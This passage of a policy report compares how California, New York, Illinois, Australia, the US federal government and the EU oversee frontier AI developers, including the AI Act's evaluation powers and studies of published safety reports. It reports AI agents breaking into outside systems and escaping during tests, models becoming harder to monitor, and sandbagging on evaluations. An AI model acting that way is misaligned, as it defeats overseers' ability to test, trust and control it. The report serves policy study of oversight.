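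California keeps oversight of AI developers separate from promotion of the industry. The emergency office has no mission to attract AI companies, although the governor who appoints its director may well want them to stay in the state. SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster to support research and innovation, but a different agency is responsible for it.

California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the office's first report. The attorney general must produce a similar report on employees' complaints from the same date. Neither report has to cover how quickly officials responded or whether they acted, so the reports will be of limited use for judging the offices themselves.

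### New York charges the developers

New York's legislature first intended the state's attorney general to oversee the RAISE Act. The final version gave this job to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The office must consider passing incident reports and internal-use summaries to the attorney general, a slightly stronger duty than California's.

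The governor is closely involved with the new office. In September 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the appointment of the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to the local radio station WRFA. He works under the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor can dismiss.

Large frontier developers must cover the office's full costs in "pro rata shares". The statute does not specify whether that means equal shares or larger ones for larger companies. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers shared it equally, each would pay $2 million. If one of them left New York, each of the other four would pay $2.5 million. Companies this large should be able to pay such amounts easily. They must also pay the fee, and the office can collect it from a company that refuses, so the fee gives them less influence over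 the office than a company has over an auditor it pays and can replace.

Under the New York State Senate's text, the office itself can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to register or to correct false information in its registration. A developer that stayed unregistered for a whole year would owe $365,000, about six hours of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. The statute does not specify how the office would stop a company from operating a frontier model in the state without registering.

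Rulemaking is the office's most important power. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, contrasts it with the narrow authority in California. New York's office can make any rules it needs to carry out the law and can consider new reporting duties if they would help safety and transparency. Duties suggested in the statute include giving more information after an incident and sending in safety frameworks. The office could therefore require incident reports to include causes and repairs, as the NRC does, without new legislation, while in California only the legislature could add that requirement.

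New York's yearly report must include any changes to the law that the office recommends. It goes to the governor and eight legislators, four of whom are from the minority party, so the governor's opponents will see it too. WRFA calls it a public report and the state may well publish it, but the statute does not require publication. The office must, however, publish the list of registered developers.

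### Illinois tells two offices at once

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) assigns oversight to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The state's constitution allows the governor to remove appointees for incompetence, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a somewhat higher bar for removal than in California or New York. Developers share the agency's costs, including any deficit from earlier years, and renew their disclosure statements every year. The agency can impose the same $1,000-a-day penalty as New York's office but has no general power to make rules.

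Illinois avoids some of California's problem because developers must send incident reports to both the agency and the attorney general. Employees can take their concerns to either. Only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the money goes into a fund tied to that office, which gives the office some incentive to bring cases.

The agency also influenced the law it now has to carry out. According to the Daily Herald, late amendments addressed concerns from the agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the group Secure AI. The amendments clarified who may conduct the yearly audits and how auditors must protect confidential information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Both the agency and Anthropic may have had sensible objections, but a legislature that listens to companies when it writes the law can weaken a regulator before any official takes office.

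### Australia, Washington and London

Australia's planned regulator cannot yet be put through most of these tests, because no draft law exists. The prime minister and three other ministers announced it on 10 November 2026, after an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for developers:

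- maintain security controls throughout development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The government intends the regulator to be a new body focused on AI safety, with technical help from the existing Australian AI Safety Institute. The ministers said in a statement quoted by iTnews that the regulator "would be able to enforce significant penalties". The government has not said how large the penalties would be, when the regulator would start or how it would define a frontier company. It also has not said who would appoint the regulator's head, who would fund the regulator or what it would publish.

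A parliamentary committee had recommended each of the six duties in an October letter. If a developer voluntarily disclosed information about an unauthorized activity, the committee also wanted to limit how far the government could use that information against the developer. The November announcement left this out, but the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar protections. Kaplow and Shavell's model suggests that whether to include such protections could affect how many incidents the regulator hears about.

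The US federal government has influence over developers even though no federal statute requires them to report to it. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and in October President Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Congress has not defined the Force's job, so the president can change that job or abolish the Force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, federal officials have a power that no state office has, but companies and the public cannot predict when they will use it.

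The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department, which also promotes the AI industry. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on security, neither of which required a vote in Parliament. No statute protects its scientists' work from another change of priorities, though the scientists themselves may be as independent-minded as any regulator's.

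### An old agency or a new one

A legislature that wants reports soon has good reason to use an existing agency. New York's Department of Financial Services had staff who knew cybersecurity and technology regulation preparing for the RAISE Act before the new office had a full-time employee. The department also has lawyers, hearing procedures and, as DWT points out, nearly a decade at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation. Australia's government, by contrast, will have to pass a law, find a head and recruit staff before its regulator can read any reports.

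Existing agencies have other priorities, though. When wildfires threaten a Californian city, the leaders of the Office of Emergency Services will focus on the fires. They know how to coordinate a response to a catastrophe, which an AI incident might one day require, but most of the documents they receive from developers will describe tests and safeguards. A single-purpose regulator could hire people to evaluate those documents and would have no other emergencies to handle.

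A new regulator might also be easier to capture. If it supervises only five companies, it depends on them for its purpose and perhaps its income. A department that also regulates hundreds of banks and insurers can survive a bitter dispute with one AI company, and it can reassign an official who has grown too close to a developer. The NRC has had a single purpose since 1975, but it still gave too much weight to the company's costs at Davis-Besse.

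New York compromises between the two by placing a specialized office inside an established department. Its design seems the most promising of the states', mainly because the office has rulemaking power. Its main weakness is that the superintendent, who must also regulate the financial industry, can set the office's priorities.

### Political control and what the laws leave out

Politicians or the people they appoint control all four bodies. This gives voters someone to hold responsible for the bodies' mistakes, though some would count it against them. If California's emergency office ignores a warning and people die, the governor cannot plausibly deny responsibility for the office. If an insulated regulator made the same mistake, nobody might be able to hold it to account until its head's term ended. The decisions also involve value judgements that experts have no special right to make, such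 as how much risk to accept for the sake of useful technology.

This argument depends heavily on publication. Voters cannot hold a governor responsible for how her officials handled a report they never learn existed. When filings are confidential and only combined figures are published each year, voters would mostly learn of a failure after it had caused visible harm, too late for the threat of losing an election to prevent it. A legislature that wants political control to work as accountability would have to make more of the office's work public, such as the number of reports it received, how long it took to answer them and how many it passed to the attorney general.

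Statutes are also a poor guide to how independent a body will be in practice. On paper, the NRC is among the better protected American regulators, because the 1974 law that created it allows the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

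An official whom the governor can fire at any time may still act boldly, because the governor supports her or because she doesn't care about keeping the job. A statute doesn't show whether a governor's aide calls before a decision, whether the office hires industry critics or former industry lobbyists, or whether a company threatens to move its headquarters.

The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act is perhaps the best evidence of how it will treat large American companies. Christoph notes that it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of gaining the power to do so, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case, and American officials denounced the decision. It was evidently willing to act under pressure, but two years is a long time in AI development.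 One case about a social network can't show what the Commission would do if a developer threatened to withhold its best model from Europe.

### A federal blueprint

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a single federal system with much stronger powers than any state has. It would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The spending test would include well-funded labs that have no customers and so fall below the states' revenue threshold.

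Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but the regulator would set minimum standards for them and could raise those standards in each review. Examiners would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The second judgement would always stay with the government. Private firms might later take over part of the first, in three steps:

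1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. An accredited firm, chosen by the developer, examines it alongside the government in each area of risk.
3. Two accredited firms do most examinations, and the government assigns one of them.

Even in the third step, the government would keep a share of the examinations so that its staff stay competent and can check the firms' results. The regulator would pay the firms from a fund that developers pay into, so no examiner would depend on a developer for payment. The blueprint also limits how much of its income a firm may earn from one developer, makes firms and government teams rotate, and restricts staff moves between examiners and the companies they examine. The state laws mostly do not cover the pressures that these rules address.

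In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions better than the unwritten criteria that ARI attributes to the current administration, while still letting officials act within hours.

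On the five questions, the blueprint does very well on rules and penalties and fairly well on money. The regulator would publish every framework and a yearly report of combined findings. But ARI leaves open who would appoint the regulator's head, and its leading example of where to house the work is the Department of Commerce, whose mission is to promote American business. The blueprint would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but also give the industry a date by which to organize opposition.

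### Whether federal law should replace the states' rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law preempts (overrides) conflicting state law, and Congress can also preempt all state regulation of a subject. How much of the state systems would remain depends on which kind of preemption Congress chooses.

Suppose a federal law required developers to report incidents within seven days. If Congress forbade all state rules on incident reporting, neither New York's 72-hour deadline nor California's 15-day deadline would apply. If the federal rule were only a floor, it would replace California's deadline but not New York's stricter one. Under ARI's version, which is similar to a floor, a developer that met the seven-day deadline would automatically satisfy California's law, provided that the federal report covered the same conduct, but would still have to meet New York's deadline.

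A floor is harder to apply when laws differ in more than one way. If the federal report were due after seven days but had to include a full analysis of the cause, it would be slower than New York's but much more informative. The companies would probably ask a court to decide which law was more protective.

Congress has moved towards a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws stand, although the new text was not yet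 public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants one national standard. Its economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the association assumed rather than measured. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate in December that inconsistent rules are especially costly for small businesses.

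This argument is weak for frontier reporting, whatever its merits for other AI laws. Most of the duties fall on large companies, which can write one framework for all three states. The states' requirements differ mainly in deadlines, fees and Illinois's audits, which are small costs for companies of this size.

A better argument for a national body is that state offices will compete for the same few experts and ask developers similar questions. Catastrophes also cross state lines. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said at the debate that the federal government should deal with such catastrophic risks. He objected to freezing state law while the technology changes, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI." In June he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against such a freeze.

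Having several offices also offers some protection against capture. If a federal regulator became too friendly with developers, New York's office could still demand a report and the state's attorney general could still sue. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, took a middle position in the debate. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would give states less reason to pass their own laws.

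The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

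Federal pressure can stop a state bill even where the legal argument is doubtful. Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a Utah state office within 15 days. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill passed a house committee without dissent but failed in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

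The existing state laws make some room for a federal system. California and New York can accept federal incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. Illinois can let a federal law replace more of its act, but only if that law also requires independent audits. California's law, SB 53, also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal agency could therefore weaken the law for one company through the terms on which it buys that company's AI models.

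*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026. This makes a bill that simply cancels the state laws less likely. But Democrats will fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so any federal reporting law still needs either the president's agreement or many Republican votes.

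## How regulators get technical information beyond the report

Officials who doubt a developer's report, or need something it leaves out, can question the company, test the model themselves, or hear from people who work there or build products on the model. The EU has given its officials the widest powers to get information in these ways, and they began using them in August 2026. American officials depend much more on what developers choose to send.

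### The EU's steps, from conversation to fine

Suppose a developer states in its Model Report that a new model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help, and someone at the AI Office doubts it.

The Office can start by talking to the company. In July, a Commission official said it intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems, both companies briefed the Commission before the public knew (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). These conversations are quick, but the company decides how much to disclose.

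The next step is a formal request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Without alleging a violation, officials can ask for the documents a developer must keep and anything else they need to check compliance. A law firm's article on Mondaq lists the developer's safeguards: the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. Those fines have the same ceiling as the Act's other fines for these developers.

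A well-written request can help officials tell when a company has left out a test result. Milgrom's disclosure argument depends on this ability, which was missing when the argument was applied to the AI laws. If officials ask the company to "describe" its cyberattack tests, it can describe only the reassuring ones. If they ask for a list of every such test since 1 March, with dates and scores, leaving one out makes the answer incomplete and exposes the company to a fine.

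The Office can also evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, allows this when the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when officials want to investigate a systemic risk across the EU. An alert from the Scientific Panel is the obvious reason for such an investigation, but the Act doesn't require one. The Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and its request for access must state the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fines.

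Before asking for access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue could show that an evaluation is unnecessary, or show which parts of the model officials need to see.

After that, the Commission can order the developer to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fines. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages (up to roughly 40,000 words), excluding annexes of evidence.

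The Commission has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if it finds an apparent violation and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

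### What officials may ask to see

The AI Act mentions only access through programming interfaces, which customers' software uses to send prompts to a model and receive its answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation is much more specific. Officials may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the servers that host the model. They may also ask to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it, for example by pausing the model partway through a task and altering what is in its working memory. Their access can match or exceed that of the developer's employees.

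The Commission has to choose access that suits the purpose of the evaluation and specify it in a formal decision. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which matter because the developer may replace the model before a slow evaluation finishes. Running 100,000 test conversations takes 100 days if the developer's interface allows 1,000 a day, but five days if it allows 20,000.

Officials can also require the developer to turn off any logging of what the officials do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could read the officials' test prompts might adjust the model to do well on them.

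The Commission can hire outside experts to do the testing, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent throughout. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt or who fails to protect confidential information.

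Twelve months is short by the standards of other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. Uuk (2026) cites this rule in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. But because so few people know how to evaluate these models, he asked the Commission to accept experts straight from the developers until August 2028 and become stricter afterwards.

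### What critics asked for and what they got

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments until April. CCIA Europe (2026) and BSA (2026) objected to much of it. CCIA Europe is the European arm of the trade association that wants a single American AI standard, and BSA is a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Uuk mostly wanted the draft to be stronger. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* gives the draft terms that differ from the final ones.

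| Request | Who made it | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefer programming interfaces and make deeper access a last resort | CCIA Europe | No order of preference, but access must suit the evaluation's purpose |
| Remove access to weights | BSA | Kept |
| Remove the power to switch off logging | CCIA Europe, BSA | Kept, though developers need only disable logging, not "disable and remove" it |
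| Require a dialogue before any request for access | BSA | Still optional |
| Let developers object to an expert | CCIA Europe | They can submit reasoned objections |
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings | CCIA Europe | 21 days, up from 14 |
| An oral hearing | BSA | Not included |
| Remove interim measures | CCIA Europe | Kept |
| Declarations of interest from experts | Uuk | Included |
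| A 12-month ban on experts joining developers afterwards | Uuk | Not included |
| Access to versions without safeguards | Uuk | Not mentioned, but developers may not impose limits that materially impede an evaluation |
| Published summaries of evaluations | Uuk | Not included |

The industry groups got more time and a limited say over experts, but the powers of access barely changed. An objection to an expert can lead to dismissal only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the Act's criteria.

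Interim measures may be the legally weakest part of the implementing regulation. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act allows them only against AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not against the underlying models. An implementing regulation can't create powers that its parent law lacks. If the Commission uses interim measures to block a model, the developer will probably make the same argument in court.

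BSA also raised a problem that the final text does not resolve. Developers often run their models on other companies' cloud servers and may have no right to give officials access to those servers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may be running it on machines unknown to the developer.

### The first requests for information

Accounts of when the AI Office sent its first requests differ by several days. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's article gives 29 August. The later date can't be right for all the requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen had said they went out that week. Mondaq's date falls on the weekend when Virkkunen posted about the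 requests on LinkedIn. Mätzler is the most likely to have seen a dated letter, because his law firm represents developers before the AI Office.

One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other set concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

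The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that some makers of the most advanced models were among them, but said others did not get a request because officials had been in close contact with them for months. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). News reports often give "more than 30" as the total for both subjects, as the Commission did on 1 September (Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*). The number of companies that had to answer the safety questions is not public.

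Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission distinguishes simple requests from those it makes by formal decision. According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company ignores the first, and can fine the company if it ignores both. Mondaq's article treats ignoring any request as grounds for a fine. The companies replied, so the difference between these accounts hasn't mattered so far.

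The replies evidently left gaps, because on 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Office asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)).

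Virkkunen said information is also missing because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A request for information cannot fix that, although a company may learn something if it has to search its logs for break-ins to answer.

The developers could also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that experts think the Act generally excludes testing before release. It also reports that a Commission official thinks the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A Commission spokesman took the same position as the official in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. If a court sided with the experts, the Office would lose much of its power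 to ask about the period before release, about which it already receives the fewest reports.

None of this had led to a finding of a violation by mid-October. In an open letter in November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

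### What an evaluator can learn at each level of access

If the AI Office goes on to evaluate a model, what it can establish depends on how much access its experts have to the model and the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets her examine the model's weights and internal calculations, and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives her information about how the company made and uses the model, such as documents, training data and the company's own test results.

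An evaluator who can only query a model can prove that it is able to do something dangerous with a single success, but will find it much harder to prove that it can't. If the model never misbehaves in 3,000 test prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than one in 1,000 similar prompts. If customers send 100 million such prompts a day, the model could still misbehave nearly 100,000 times daily. The calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

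This assumption is doubtful for recent models, which may recognize a test and deliberately do badly, a behaviour known as sandbagging. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, warned in 2025 that its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results. Uuk cited this warning to support the Commission's wider powers.

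Refusals can also hide a model's capabilities. Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 questions about making a biological weapon and it refuses them all. She can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was only trained not to share it. If she can fine-tune the model, she can train the refusals away and ask again. If it then answers 400 questions correctly, it has dangerous knowledge that only the refusals keep from users. Someone could get that knowledge by finding a way around the refusals or stealing the weights. That is why Uuk wanted access to both the released version and one without safeguards.

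An evaluator with white-box access can also compute which small changes to a prompt are most likely to make the model misbehave, instead of guessing. She can check the model's internal calculations for signs that it has identified the situation as a test. Researchers still interpret those calculations imperfectly, so finding a worrying sign is more informative than finding none.

Even the full weights don't show how the company tested the model or how its staff use it. To learn that, the evaluator needs to read internal documents and talk to staff. An internal message about a failed test could quickly reveal a problem that a month of experiments might miss. Documents also help the evaluator decide what to investigate, although they contain only what the company's staff noticed and wrote down.

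| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What she cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | That it lacks an ability, if it may be refusing or sandbagging |
| Internals and fine-tuning | What the model can do without its safeguards, and whether it may be hiding an ability | How the company trains, tests and uses it |
| Documents and staff | What the company knew, when it knew, and how it uses the model | Dangers nobody at the company has found |

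Outside evaluators rarely get more access than the first row describes. Charnock and colleagues, in a January 2026 study that Uuk cites, found that evaluators typically work through an interface and can't examine a model's weights or internal calculations. On paper, the EU's regulation gives the AI Office access to everything in the second row and to the documents in the third.

It may not be able to use them. It has about 125 staff, which Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, considers far too few. It has hired Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It may also have trouble getting access to models. The New Indian Express reports that American export-control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. A fine would not solve this problem,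 because the developer's own government would be forbidding it to comply.

### What American officials can demand

No American state has an equivalent of Article 92. If an official in California doubted the same claim about cyberattacks, she could check it against the company's published report, incident reports and internal-use summaries. SB 53 gives her office no power to demand the underlying test results or run its own tests. California's attorney general can seek documents when investigating a possible violation, and could demand more through a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a violation.

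New York's office is better placed because it could use its rulemaking power to require information such as the full results behind a summary or the logs from an incident. It would still have no express right to test a model, so the new centre at Binghamton University would presumably need developers' cooperation to examine anything unreleased.

In Illinois, the law gives private auditors the job of examining the company from the inside, so the agency will mostly read their findings. Information that one regulator compels a developer to disclose could help officials elsewhere, but they won't automatically receive it. Answers to the AI Office, for example, are confidential, and Californian officials have no right to see them.

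### Employees and customers

All of these powers work through the company's management, which gathers the documents and approves the answers. Employees can tell officials things that management would rather not disclose, and can also suggest what to ask for. Management can easily answer a vague request for "relevant tests" selectively, but if an engineer has told officials that a particular test failed in March, officials can ask for that test by name.

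The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that lets workers report violations confidentially (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). AP also reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Mondaq's article describes a narrower power. It says the Office can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates AI systems under its own authority, including products that a developer builds on its own model. Officials could therefore interview people about a company's chatbot, but they might not be able to interview engineers working on a model that the company had not yet used in any product.

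California's SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general or federal authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who reported that the company had cancelled its safety tests would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and update them monthly on any investigation. Internal reports can get a problem fixed sooner, but they go to management, and the regulator may never hear of the problem.

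Whistleblowers are an irregular source of information. They see one part of the company, can misunderstand it, and may have a grievance. Many of the engineers who know most about the leading models work in California, where European protections against retaliation would be hard to enforce. A regulator that hears nothing from a company's employees can't conclude that the company has no problems.

The AI Office also has a channel for business customers that build products on a developer's model and suspect the developer of breaking the rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. These businesses see how the model behaves in real use, but they depend on the developer, which could raise their prices or cut them off. Uuk asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation contains no such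 rule, although the Commission can withhold documents in exceptional cases if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied them.

### Keeping the information secret

Developers object that sharing more information with a regulator leaves more for thieves to steal. Model weights are the most serious case. At two bytes per parameter, the 5 × 10^11-parameter model in the earlier example takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied the weights would have the whole product and could train away its safeguards.

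BSA made this argument in the consultation, citing a RAND study that identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. It added that regulators elsewhere tell developers to guard their weights strictly, so demanding that developers hand them over contradicts the rest of the policy. It also said that governments with weaker security or hostile intentions could cite the EU's demand as a precedent. Neither BSA nor CCIA Europe mentioned a case in which a regulator had lost a developer's weights, but this is weak reassurance because regulators have had little chance to lose any.

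The best reply is that officials can examine weights without taking a copy. They can work at the developer's offices or run experiments on an isolated computer that the weights cannot leave. BSA itself proposed secure environments like these as an alternative. The Commission could arrange this under the final regulation, which permits access to weights without requiring the developer to send them anywhere. Casper and colleagues also answered the objection by recommending such physical and legal safeguards.

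A secure room at the developer's offices makes the logging dispute harder to resolve, though. The developer would run the computers that officials use to test its model and could watch what they do. If it switches off its logs, as the Commission can demand, it loses a way to detect an intruder or a dishonest expert. CCIA Europe pointed out that the AI Act requires developers to protect their models against such threats. BSA suggested a logging procedure that both sides agree on. One version might be a sealed record that the developer could open only after the evaluation, which would preserve evidence of a theft without revealing the tests in advance.

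Weights are also a small part of what regulators receive. An incident report may describe a flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed, and a Model Report may explain how its safeguards work. Officials need to keep these documents and compare them over time, so they can't evaluate them in a single visit to a secure room. California and New York exempt confidential reports from public-records requests, which prevents competitors and journalists from obtaining them that way but doesn't protect them from hackers. The AI Act requires authorities to have adequate cybersecurity and to delete information they no longer need. The implementing regulation extends these duties to outside experts.

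In the EU, developers also worry that their secrets could lawfully reach a rival. Suppose the Commission wants to fine company A for poor safeguards and uses company B's documents to show what good ones look like. A has a right to defend itself, so it can see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with B's business secrets blacked out. A's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they must not be A's employees or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with A or a competitor within three years of the investigation, both the adviser and A must tell the Commission.

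B can mark what it considers secret, but must justify each claim if the Commission asks. If the Commission disagrees, it gives B a week to object before disclosing the information, and can overrule the objection with a reasoned decision. CCIA Europe thought a week was too short for a large set of documents, but the final text keeps that deadline. People who voluntarily send the Commission documents are treated as having agreed to this kind of access. An outside researcher with evidence against a developer should therefore expect that the developer's lawyers may read it.

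## Studies of the reports developers publish

Hardly anyone outside a few government offices has read the confidential reports, so researchers can't yet say how good they are. Researchers have instead studied the safety frameworks and model reports that developers publish. A company may well tell officials more than it tells the public, particularly in Europe, but one that publishes vague reports has little reason to give California a precise confidential summary.

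### What the scoring studies found

The longest-running of these studies measures companies' openness in general. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, from the sources of their training data to their models' effects on the economy. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

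Part of that fall comes from changes in the method. The researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

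The index covers energy use and data workers as well as dangerous capabilities, so a high score, such as IBM's leading 95, doesn't mean that a company is safe. Its most useful finding for a safety regulator is that companies usually publish test results but explain their methods too briefly for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model trained on a safety test's questions can pass it without being any safer. The news site CalMatters reported from the same research that only three of the 13 companies regularly report incidents.

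The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on safety. Seven AI and governance experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies graded before, four did worse than in December 2025 and one did better.

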